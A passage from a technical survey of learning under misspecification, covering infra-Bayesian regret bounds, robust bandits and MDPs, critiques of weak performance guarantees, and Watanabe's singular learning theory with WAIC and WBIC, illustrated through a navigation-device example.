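If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimator's errors grow more slowly than T, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep regret below T^p for any p < 1. The upper and lower bounds on regret can leave a gap. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T, ignoring estimation error.

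Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which each combination of state and action has a credal set over the next state and reward. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they obtain a regret of Õ(H√(S³AT)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was Õ(H²(SAT²)^(1/3)). The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, as T^(1/2) rather than T^(2/3), but faster with the number of states. The older bound's extra factor of H comes from a different limit on rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

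The proof shows that a learner can do without most of the detail in the full credal sets, which may be complicated. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust decision process with a much simpler hypothesis that recommends one action per state and step. This hypothesis places a single lower limit on the expected reward plus a value for the next state, and it leaves all other actions unconstrained. It is true whenever the original is true, and a learner with low regret against it also has low regret against the original.

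They also improve Kosoy's earlier result for *robust linear bandits*, where linear equations connect the hypothesis to the distributions it allows. Their bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space, as in the ordinary linear case, while Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. Neither of Appel and Kosoy's two results comes with an efficient algorithm, so they show how much experience a learner needs but not that learning from it is computationally feasible.

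### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave an efficient algorithm for one linear case. An arm x and an outcome y are points in two Euclidean balls, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For instance, an arm might be a mixture of fertilizers and an outcome the yields of two crops. One hypothesis could fix the total yield for each mixture and leave the split between the crops open. A technical condition also rules out equations whose solutions only just touch the ball of outcomes.

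If we write an arm and its average outcome as one vector (1, x, y), the equations confine this vector to a linear subspace. The learner has to find out enough about that subspace. Without noise, it could add a new direction each time it saw a vector outside the span of the directions it already knew. It might never discover the whole subspace, because the adversary might never use some of it, but the unused parts can't hurt the learner.

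Real observations are noisy, so the learner records what it knows in an ellipsoid instead. The simplest version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

1. Treat the average outcomes inside the current ellipsoid as the possible ones. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose that arm.
2. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst case over its possible outcomes.
3. Play this arm for n rounds and average the observed outcomes.
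4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts out small and leaves out many of the adversary's real options, so the learner underestimates how bad the worst case can be. The learner is therefore pessimistic about which option in the ellipsoid the adversary will choose, but optimistic about which options the adversary has. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns almost the guaranteed value over the block. If it isn't, the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner discovers that the adversary has options the ellipsoid left out.

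Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows with log n. A block that causes an enlargement can add up to about n to the regret. Any other block adds about √n, because the noise in its average is about 1/√n. The total regret is roughly n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3).

A fixed block length wastes rounds when the learner could tell early that an arm is bad. The improved algorithm replaces the hard edge of the ellipsoid with a penalty that grows as outcomes move away from what the learner expects. It checks the penalty after every observation and ends the block once the evidence is strong enough. This reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which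 worked from their notes. No learner can improve on the √T rate here, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with that lower bound.

Choosing the arm still means maximizing a minimum, which can be hard to compute. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The result is a quadratic optimization problem with nine constraints, whatever the dimensions of the two balls. A polynomial-time method exists for problems with a fixed number of quadratic constraints.

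Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex (the multidimensional version of a triangle), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis. The first case is discouraging because a simplex is the natural shape when each outcome belongs to one of several categories. In all three cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

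NP-hardness is about the worst instances, so a learner could still do well on typical ones. But the efficient result covers only a narrow class, and Kosoy and Pathak describe it as at the boundary of what is tractable. For robust reinforcement learning, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret proportional to √T.

### Experiments with Knightian uncertainty

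Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. In a safe world, neither arm has this risk. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about which world it was in, whereas the Bayesian agents assigned a probability to each. The table gives the median total regret for the agents that always took the action they currently valued most.

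| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Probability it gave to a risky world | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

Judging by the figures, each run lasted 100 rounds and each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. A pull of that arm then earns 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and the misinformed Bayesian about 63 times. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds and lost 0.4 each time.

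The misinformed Bayesian did badly because its prior gave the risky world a probability of only 1%. That is still above zero, so the truth was in its hypothesis class and the experiment was realizable. Under that prior, the trapped arm seems to be worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, twice as much as the other arm. The agent corrects its mistake after the first catastrophe, since safe worlds have none, but by then it has usually pulled the trapped arm dozens of times. Any probability of risk above 4% would have made the trapped arm look worse. The Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, even at the 95th percentile, where both had a regret of 144. The test therefore supports Knightian uncertainty as protection against a bad prior on a rare disaster, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the true process is missing from the class.

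Another of their experiments comes closer to non-realizability. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second arm does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly adversarial mechanism picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4. Its expected loss relative to the first arm is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always takes the first arm can lose 0.5 relative to the second. Some of the Bayesian agents that Aryal and colleagues used for comparison chose the wrong arm, but these agents were all certain of one exact pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two intervals would have made the same choice as their agent.

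Neither experiment measured maximin regret. Aryal and colleagues compared each agent with one that knew the true world completely, and by that measure the infra-Bayesian agent's regret grows in proportion to time. In a safe world, the agent gets 0.3 per round from the worse arm, which is about the most it could guarantee if the world might be risky. By Appel and Kosoy's standard, it therefore has almost no regret unless its class also contains the hypothesis that the world is safe.

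### Mistakes that can't be undone

In the trap bandit, the agent can keep playing after a catastrophe, but Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, considers actions with permanent consequences. Suppose there are two environments. In one, going left on the first move leads to Heaven, with the best possible reward forever, and going right leads to Hell. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. Whichever way the learner goes, it has enormous regret in one of the environments, so the class isn't learnable.

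Infra-Bayesianism has this problem too, because every ordinary environment is also a partial hypothesis. A designer could put both environments into one credal set, but this would remove the regret without making the learner any safer. The worst case of either move would then be Hell, so the benchmark would be Hell too.

The positive theorems assume that no mistake is permanent. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each episode starts afresh, so the effects of a disaster end with the episode. Matolcsi reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states. It requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. He adds that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve the problem of traps, or mistakes the agent can't recover from, and that classical learning theory has no good answer to it either. The limitation is still serious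 for a theory about agents in the physical world, where many mistakes are permanent.

### A guarantee that allows foolish behaviour

Matolcsi concludes that the performance guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", although he thinks the theory may bring useful ones closer. Most of his examples are of agents that satisfy their regret bound and still behave stupidly.

Here is one of them with simplified losses. Each day a light is green or red. The agent loses 3 if the light is red and nothing if it is green. It can also press a button, which adds 1 to its loss and does nothing else. Each hypothesis in its class gives an interval for the probability of red, and the same interval applies every day. One policy is to press the button every day as long as the lights have alternated, and never again after the first break in the pattern.

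This policy has low regret for every hypothesis in the class. Under most of them, a long run of alternating lights is so unlikely that the agent soon stops pressing. The exception is the hypothesis that the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Under that hypothesis, the adversary's worst option is to make every light red, so that the agent loses 3 per day. If the lights alternate, the agent loses only 2.5 per day, 1.5 from the lights and 1 from pressing the button. So if the lights really do alternate, the agent presses a useless button forever and still does better than its guarantee.

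A more specific hypothesis prevents this. If the class contains the hypothesis that every second light is green, the guaranteed loss falls to 1.5 per day, which is too low for the agent to keep pressing. The hypothesis doesn't have to capture the whole pattern. Suppose the light is red on days whose number is *square-free* (not divisible by any square above 1, such as 4 or 9). About 61% of days are red, for an average loss of 1.82 per day. No model with finitely many states generates this sequence, so a classical learner whose class contains only such models may press the button throughout. An infra-Bayesian learner could use the partial hypothesis that the light is green on every fourth and every ninth day, with the other days left open. Its guaranteed loss is 2 per day. Since the lights alone account for 1.82, the agent can press on at most about 18% of days in the long run.

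This is the strongest argument for partial hypotheses in Matolcsi's review. A simple, true description of part of the world provides a guarantee that an ordinary hypothesis class of similar complexity doesn't. But the guarantee is weak when the hypothesis's worst case is much worse than what actually happens.

When that difference is large, the theorem allows the agent to forget what it has learned. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, and none of its hypotheses accounts for so much good luck. The agent is now doing better than any of its guarantees, so its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent has to explore, and that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that his agent had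 already burned its hand many times, and that it was strange for the weather to make a difference.

Both are partly right, since the regret bound allows this behaviour but doesn't cause it. Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude it, and suggested that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. She then noticed that two true hypotheses, one more specific than the other, may have no optimal policy in common, and withdrew the proposal in that form. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out every way this might help.

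### How detailed do the hypotheses have to be?

Partial hypotheses are attractive because they can leave out most of the world. But if a learner needs hypotheses that account for nearly everything good that happens to it, those hypotheses may have to be almost as detailed as complete descriptions of the world. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find a class of hypotheses detailed enough to be useful and small enough to fit inside an agent.

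One proposed solution is to summarize everything the agent doesn't model. A hypothesis could be that the stove always burns and that all other events cause at most some fixed average loss. Matolcsi argues that it is hard to choose the period for this average. If the period is a fixed number of days, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually makes every such hypothesis false. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis may be impossible to test in time. His example is a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things into gold. The agent can test this only by burning its hand for that long.

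In reply to the general objection, Kosoy argues that a prior can probably be both rich and tractable. She says a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost achieves this, and fails only because of a separation in complexity theory (roughly, P ≠ NP) that some variation of the prior might avoid. She also points to deep learning, where simple algorithms work across many domains, and suspects that such a prior explains why. She proposes that agents could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do.

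The success of deep learning is good evidence that learning can be much easier in practice than worst-case theory suggests, but it is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesian learners, because deep learning systems don't search over credal sets or maximize lower expectations. Kosoy and Pathak's later hardness results show that planning with credal sets can be intractable even in simple geometric settings. But the simplified hypotheses in Appel and Kosoy's proof need only one inequality per state and step, which suggests that the credal sets themselves don't have to be detailed. Most of the detail is then in the list of states, and Appel and Kosoy's regret bound still grows with the number of states to the power of 3/2.

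### When no partial hypothesis is true

Maximin regret covers only environments that are consistent with some hypothesis in the class. If the true environment isn't consistent with any of them, the theorems imply nothing about the learner's reward. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm discards a hypothesis once its total distance from the estimates exceeds β. If every hypothesis is false, the algorithm may discard them all and then have no basis for choosing an action.

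The same restriction applies to prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that predicts a set of labels, such as the symbols that could come next in a computer program. A prediction is correct if it contains the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Depending on the hypothesis class, the number of mistakes in N rounds is constant or grows as √N or N, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy assumes throughout that one of the set-valued hypotheses is true and explicitly leaves aside the case where none is.

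A designer can ensure that the class contains a true hypothesis by adding weaker ones, down to the empty claim that anything may happen. For a finite class in Appel and Kosoy's theory, this requires little extra data, because β grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so doubling the class adds about 0.7. In the prediction setting, the added hypotheses can lead to many more mistakes. Kosoy gives an example with n positions and n hypotheses, each of which fixes the label at one position and leaves the others open. Every wrong guess eliminates only one hypothesis, so a learner may make n − 1 mistakes. With 1,000 such hypotheses it may make 999, while a learner with 1,000 ordinary hypotheses need make at most about 10.

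A hypothesis that is only slightly false can still be useful. Suppose the true distribution always stays within a Hellinger distance of 0.01 of the credal set. Enlarging the set by that much, as Appel and Kosoy do for infinite classes, makes the hypothesis true. The guaranteed reward falls by at most about 0.014 per round, which adds up to 14 over 1,000 rounds and keeps growing. But the distance must stay this small for every action and history. Appel and Kosoy criticize guarantees of this kind in ordinary reinforcement learning, because realistic approximations tend to be good in some regions and fail badly outside them. They instead propose credal sets that are narrow where the approximation is good and wide elsewhere, which requires a hypothesis that correctly marks where the approximation stops working.

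## How singular learning theory treats a model that cannot represent the truth

Infra-Bayesian guarantees no longer apply when every partial hypothesis in the class is false. Singular learning theory still gives results in that case, but only when the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution q.

In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) defends this assumption with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Anyone who uses a model of independent samples with a prior over its parameters treats the data as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. By the theorem, an exchangeable sequence behaves like independent samples from some q, which may itself be random. Watanabe concludes that a statistician who uses such a model can't consistently deny that q exists.

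This shows what the statistician is committed to, but the data need not comply, as with the coin tosses in doubling blocks.

### The least wrong distribution

Suppose a navigation device records the position of a parked car once a second. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction. The car is at the point (0, 0), on a road that runs east to west, but the device's map shows the road one metre too far north. The device assumes that the car is on the mapped road, at (w, 1), and estimates w, but no value of w gives the car's true position.

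Each parameter w gives a distribution p_w over readings. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, starts from its expected log loss,

L(w) = −E_q[log p_w(X)] = S + D(q||p_w),

where S is the entropy of q, the loss of a forecaster who knows q exactly. The logarithms are natural, so losses are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For the device, S is 2.84 and D(q||p_w) is (w² + 1)/2. The smallest loss, L0, is therefore 3.34, at w = 0. The best in-class distribution p0 centres the readings on (0, 1), and the approximation gap D(q||p0) is 0.5.

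A Bayesian learner ends up near p0. Let w0 be an optimal parameter, and let f(x, w) = log(p0(x)/p_w(x)) be the extra loss of w on one observation. The posterior odds of w against w0 are the prior odds times exp(−Σf), summing over all n observations. The sum Σf averages n(L(w) − L0), which grows with n unless w is also optimal. For w = 0.5, the extra loss averages 0.125 per reading, so after 100 readings the odds against it are typically about 270,000 to 1. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the smallest loss even when none of them is true.

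After 10,000 readings, the device's posterior for w has a standard deviation of one centimetre. It puts almost all its probability within two or three centimetres of (0, 1), which is a metre from the car's true position. A narrow posterior means that the learner has found w0 precisely, but it doesn't measure how far p0 is from q.

Several parameters may share the smallest loss. Watanabe assumes that they all give the same distribution p0, which always holds if the truth is realizable or the optimum is regular. The assumption fails for a fair coin modeled with two candidate biases, 0.4 and 0.6, because they have the same loss but give different distributions.

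### Counting the nearly optimal parameters

How fast the learner approaches p0 depends on how many parameters are almost as good as the best. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that L(w) − L0 is below a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) becomes proportional to

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the *real log canonical threshold*. The whole number m is its *multiplicity*, and when m is 1 the formula has no logarithm.

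Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. If the excess loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval is a fraction √ε of the range, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the fraction is ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the excess loss is below ε for 1% of the parameters under w² and 10% under w⁴. Good parameters are therefore easier to find by chance when λ is smaller.

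The device has an excess loss of w²/2, so its λ is 1/2. Now suppose the mapped road starts at a junction at (0, 1) and runs only east. A programmer could rule out positions west of the junction by writing the car's position as (w², 1). The excess loss is then w⁴/2 and λ is 1/4. The curvature of the loss is zero at the optimum, so the model is singular there. If the car were parked four metres further east, the optima would be w = 2 and w = −2. The loss would be roughly quadratic around each, so λ would be 1/2 again. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the truth as well as the model.

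In a regular model with d parameters, the loss is approximately a sum of d squares. Each square has a learning coefficient of 1/2, and the coefficients of separate terms add, so λ = d/2. When the terms are multiplied instead, λ is the smallest of their coefficients, so w₁²w₂⁴ has a λ of 1/4. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as a description length. Specifying the parameters precisely enough to halve a small excess loss takes about λ more bits.

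Redundant parameters can each add much less than 1/2 to λ. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives the example of a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single one. The model has three parameters (two means and a mixing proportion), but λ is 3/4 rather than the 3/2 expected if each added 1/2.

The prior doesn't change λ as long as its density is positive and finite at the optimum. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for statisticians who want an objective prior, is zero at singularities. Watanabe (2022) points out in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that λ is then at least d/2, so a singular model loses its advantage under this prior.

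When no parameter is true, the tolerance has to be measured from L0. Takio and Suzuki define λ using the divergence from the truth, D(q||p_w), which works only in the realizable case. For the device, this divergence is never below 0.5, so no parameter would count as nearly optimal at a small tolerance. *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) avoids this by first subtracting the smallest divergence.

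### Keeping the noise below the signal

The learner doesn't observe L(w). It has only the losses on its sample, and chance can make a bad parameter look good. Watanabe's renormalizable condition limits how much this matters. It requires constants A > 0 and ε > 0 such that

L(w) − L0 ≥ A · D(p0||p_w) whenever D(p0||p_w) ≤ ε.

The left side measures how much worse p_w predicts the real data than p0 does, and the right side measures how different p_w is from p0. The condition rules out distributions that differ from p0 but predict the data almost as well.

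Realizable cases satisfy the condition with A = 1, because p0 is q and so L(w) − L0 equals D(p0||p_w). Regular cases satisfy it because L(w) − L0 grows at least as fast as some positive quadratic around the single optimum, while D(p0||p_w) grows at most quadratically. A case that is neither realizable nor regular has to be checked individually. The device with its car at the junction is one such case, and it satisfies the condition with A = 1 because L(w) − L0 and D(p0||p_w) both equal w⁴/2. It would fail the condition if the mapped road curved around the car so that neighbouring points on the road were almost equally far from the car.

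The original device, with its position at (w, 1), shows how the condition affects the noise. The extra loss on a reading with east coordinate x is w²/2 − wx. Over n readings, the total extra loss has a mean of nw²/2 and a standard deviation of √n·|w|. For w = 0.1 and 100 readings, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so w = 0.1 often has a lower total loss than the optimum. With 10,000 readings, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so this is very unlikely.

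The same holds in general. Near p0, the divergence D(p0||p_w) is about half the average of f² under p0. If the data came from p0, the variance of the total extra loss would therefore be about 2n·D(p0||p_w). Under the renormalizable condition, this variance is at most 2/A times the mean of the total extra loss. The standard deviation therefore grows no faster than the square root of the mean, and the mean exceeds it once the mean is well above 1. Only parameters with an excess loss of around 1/n or less can fit the data about as well as the optimum.

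The data come from q, however, not p0. Watanabe's later work uses a condition that allows for this, called *relatively finite variance*:

E_q[f(X, w)²] ≤ c · (L(w) − L0) for some constant c and every w.

The newer condition bounds the noise under q, the distribution that generates the data, as the proof requires. The older renormalizable condition bounds the noise only under p0, the best model. The older condition implies the newer one if the ratio q/p0 is bounded, so that no outcome is vastly more common in reality than under the best model. The device satisfies both conditions because its extra loss depends only on the east coordinate, which has the same distribution under q and p0.

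Takio and Suzuki note that regular and realizable cases also satisfy the newer condition. Watanabe warns that it can fail when the truth is unrealizable and singular. This matters for neural networks, which are singular and rarely contain the exact truth.

### How the proof works

In a regular model, the loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the posterior is approximately normal. The quadratic approximation fails in a singular model, where the optimal parameters may form curves that cross. For example, if the excess loss is w₁²w₂², every point on either axis is optimal, and no positive definite quadratic describes the loss where the axes meet.

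Watanabe deals with this by changing the coordinates. Write K(w) for the excess loss L(w) − L0, and assume that K is *analytic*, so that a power series describes it near every point. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, published in 1964, then provides new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which K is locally a simple product:

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d).

Changing coordinates stretches some regions of the parameter space and shrinks others. The prior, corrected for this, becomes a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates in all the local coordinate systems the theorem supplies. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this value in any one of these systems.

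For instance, suppose the excess loss is w₁² + w₂². Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The factor in brackets is never zero, so it doesn't affect the result. The factor u₁² gives k₁ = 1, and the stretching factor |u₁| gives h₁ = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches d/2 for two regular parameters. The loss w₁²w₂² is already a product. Each coordinate gives 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

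The noise condition comes in next. If the average of f² is at most a multiple of K, then f must shrink towards zero at least as fast as the square root of K. In the new coordinates, we can therefore divide f by u^k, short for u₁^(k₁) · … · u_d^(k_d), without getting 0/0 at the optimum. The total extra loss on n observations becomes

n·u^(2k) − √n · u^k · ξ_n(u),

where the random function ξ_n(u) approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. Without the condition, the noise could be infinitely large relative to u^k, and the central limit theorem would have nothing stable to act on.

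With t = n·u^(2k), the total extra loss is t − √t·ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The sample size matters only because it determines how much prior probability lies at an excess loss of t/n, an amount proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Watanabe took the word "renormalizable" from physics, where it describes systems that follow a universal law after rescaling.

### Loss per observation and total loss

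Let G_n be the expected log loss of the learner's next forecast after n observations. Ordinary Bayesian updating corresponds to a temperature of 1 in the language of statistical physics, which Watanabe uses. At that temperature, and under the noise condition, the average of G_n over samples is

E[G_n] = L0 + λ/n, plus terms smaller than 1/n.

The *free energy* F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner's prior and model give to the whole sample. This probability is a product of the learner's successive forecasts, so F_n is also the total log loss from forecasting the observations one at a time. Watanabe shows that

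F_n = n·Ln(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a random term that stays bounded in probability,

where Ln(w0) is the average loss on the sample at an optimal parameter. On average, Ln(w0) equals L0. The two formulas fit together because E[G_n] is the expected increase in the free energy from one more observation, and λ log n increases by about λ/n at each step.

The device illustrates both. With a flat prior on w, its expected forecasting loss after n readings exceeds L0 by exactly ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is close to 1/(2n). Adding these terms from the second reading to the Nth gives exactly ½ log N, the device's expected regret against p0. But p0 loses 0.5 nats more per reading than a forecaster who knows q. The table shows how both losses grow, along with the leading term ¼ log n for the singular version with its car at the junction.

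| Readings | Regret against p0, position (w, 1) | Regret against p0, position (w², 1) | Loss of p0 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 500,000 |

The learner's excess loss over the truth has two parts. The part from learning grows like λ log n, and the part from the approximation gap grows like n·D(q||p0). When the model is wrong by a fixed amount, the second part soon dominates. Singularities make the learning part smaller but can't reduce the gap.

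An argument like the one behind Ryabko's inequality also gives the term λ log n as an upper bound. That inequality limits the regret against a hypothesis to the logarithm of one over its prior weight. A single value of a continuous parameter has zero weight, but the set of parameters within ε of the optimum has weight V(ε). The expected total regret against p0 is therefore at most log(1/V(ε)) + nε. When m is 1, choosing ε = 1/n makes this bound λ log n plus a constant. The bound doesn't use the noise condition, so it holds even if the condition fails. We need the condition to show that the regret actually grows this fast, and to get the loss of each forecast.

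The two formulas can favour different models. Suppose the map is off by 10 centimetres, which makes the approximation gap 0.005. A more flexible device drops the map and estimates both coordinates, so it has no gap, but its λ is 1 instead of 1/2. By expected loss on the next reading, the flexible device is better once 1/n is below 0.005 + 1/(2n), which happens after 100 readings. By free energy, it is better once log n is below 0.005n + ½ log n, which happens after about 650 readings if we ignore the constant terms. Between these points, the flexible device makes better forecasts, but its total loss over all the readings is still higher. Someone who chooses models by free energy would therefore keep the wrong map for too long if the aim is to predict the next reading.

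A similar trade-off occurs inside a single model. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* divides the parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest loss L_k and learning coefficient λ_k. Most of the posterior lies in the region where nL_k + λ_k log n is smallest. Suppose one region contains p0, and another has a loss 0.01 higher but a coefficient 5 lower. The posterior stays mostly in the worse region until n reaches about 4,200, then shifts abruptly to the region containing p0. Concentration near p0 is therefore guaranteed only for large samples, and the same review observes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network.

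### Estimating the losses without knowing q

All these formulas contain L0 and λ, which depend on the unknown q. Watanabe devised two quantities that a statistician can compute from the sample, the model and the prior alone. The *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC) estimates the expected loss on the next observation. The *widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (WBIC) estimates the free energy.

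WAIC starts from the training loss T_n, which is the average loss of the learner's final forecast on the observations it has already used. This is too low, because those observations shaped the posterior. WAIC corrects it with the posterior variance of each observation's log probability:

WAIC = T_n + (1/n) · Σ Var_w[log p_w(X_i)].

The variance is large for observations on which the plausible parameters disagree. For the device, T_n is on average about 1/(2n) below L0. Adding the correction of about 1/n puts WAIC on average about 1/(2n) above L0, which agrees with E[G_n]. In general, the expected value of WAIC matches E[G_n] up to terms smaller than 1/n. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well each observation is forecast from all the others, gives the same result for large independent samples.

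Watanabe tested these estimates on 8×8 matrices with added noise, where the true matrix had rank 2 and the model allowed rank 6. The learning coefficient was 24, and half the number of non-redundant parameters was 30. Over 200 trials with 200 samples each, the average excess loss on new data was 0.117, close to the predicted 24/200 = 0.12. WAIC gave an average of 0.118, and the older Akaike criterion, which counts parameters, gave 0.150. The experiment supports the theory for singular models, but it doesn't test the case where the model cannot represent the truth, because the true matrix was in the model.

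WAIC is right on average but can mislead on a particular sample. Watanabe shows that

(G_n − L0) + (WAIC − Ln(w0)) = 2λ/n, plus terms smaller than 1/n.

When a sample happens to produce an unusually good forecast, WAIC makes the forecast look unusually bad, and vice versa. In the matrix experiment, the standard deviation was 0.025 for the true excess loss and 0.024 for the WAIC estimate. The typical difference between the two was 0.049, the sum of the standard deviations, as expected if one quantity rises exactly when the other falls. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem. Watanabe proposes an *adjusted cross-validation*, which combines leave-one-out tests on half the sample with forecasts of the other half. This reduced the typical difference to 0.039.

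WBIC replaces a difficult integral with an average. The statistician weakens the data by raising each likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, and then averages the total sample loss nLn(w) over the resulting broader posterior. To see why this works, suppose that the excess loss is w² and ignore the noise. The weakened posterior is proportional to exp(−βnw²), and the average of nw² under it is 1/(2β). For w⁴ the average is 1/(4β). In both cases it is λ/β, so with β = 1/log n the total is

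WBIC = n·Ln(w0) + λ log n, plus a random error of order √(log n).

These are the leading terms of the free energy. In the matrix experiment, WBIC was 0.49 per sample after subtracting the sample entropy, compared with 0.48 for the asymptotic formula with the known λ. The ordinary Bayesian information criterion, which replaces λ with half the number of non-redundant parameters, gave 0.64. Over 200 samples, the ordinary criterion differs from the formula by 32 nats, enough to reverse a choice between models.

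Liu and Suzuki say that WBIC has the same expansion as the free energy, even for singular or unrealizable models. The noise condition holds automatically if a model is only singular or only unrealizable, but if it is both, the expansion depends on this condition, which nobody can check directly without knowing the true distribution q.

Neither criterion reveals the approximation gap, because L0 is the gap plus the entropy, and the entropy is also unknown. The device's L0 of 3.34 could come from a correct model of noisier readings. Comparing models can help, though not if they all share the same mistake. If the flexible device's WAIC is about 0.5 lower after many readings, the original model's gap must be about 0.5 or more.

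A statistician can also estimate λ. Watanabe's method computes WBIC at two values of β, subtracts one from the other to cancel the unknown n·Ln(w0), and divides the result by the difference in 1/β. Takio and Suzuki instead subtract nT_n from WBIC and divide by log n. In their simulations, their estimator had lower bias and variance than Watanabe's. But the error bound for both methods shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand observations to a million reduces the bound by less than a third.

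Lau and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks, where nobody can sample the whole posterior. They start from a trained network with parameters w* and use noisy gradient steps to explore its neighbourhood, with a penalty for moving too far away. Their estimate of the *local* learning coefficient is nβ times the average increase in sample loss over its value at w*, with β = 1/log n. They found it accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theoretical values are available. In an image classifier, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. These estimates describe the loss near the solution that training found, which need not be near p0.

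## Where the singular-learning formulas change or no longer apply

According to Watanabe's formulas, the expected loss of the learner's next forecast is about λ/n above L0, the loss of the best in-class distribution. This holds if the noise stays below the signal near the optimum, only one distribution is best, the observations are independent and the sample is large, but any of these assumptions can fail.

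### A road that bends around the car

Watanabe gives an example that violates his renormalizable condition, and we can restate it using the navigation device. The car is still at (0, 0), but the mapped road now runs through the points (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The device is given the shape of the road and estimates a. The squared distance from the car to a point on the road is a⁴ + 1, so the best point is again (0, 1), one metre too far north. The excess loss at a is a⁴/2.

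Near this point, the road almost follows a circle around the car. If the device moves its estimate a = 0.1 metres along the road, the divergence from p0 is about a²/2, or 0.005, but the excess loss is only 0.00005. The ratio of excess loss to divergence is about a², which goes to zero as the estimate approaches the optimum, so no positive constant A satisfies the condition.

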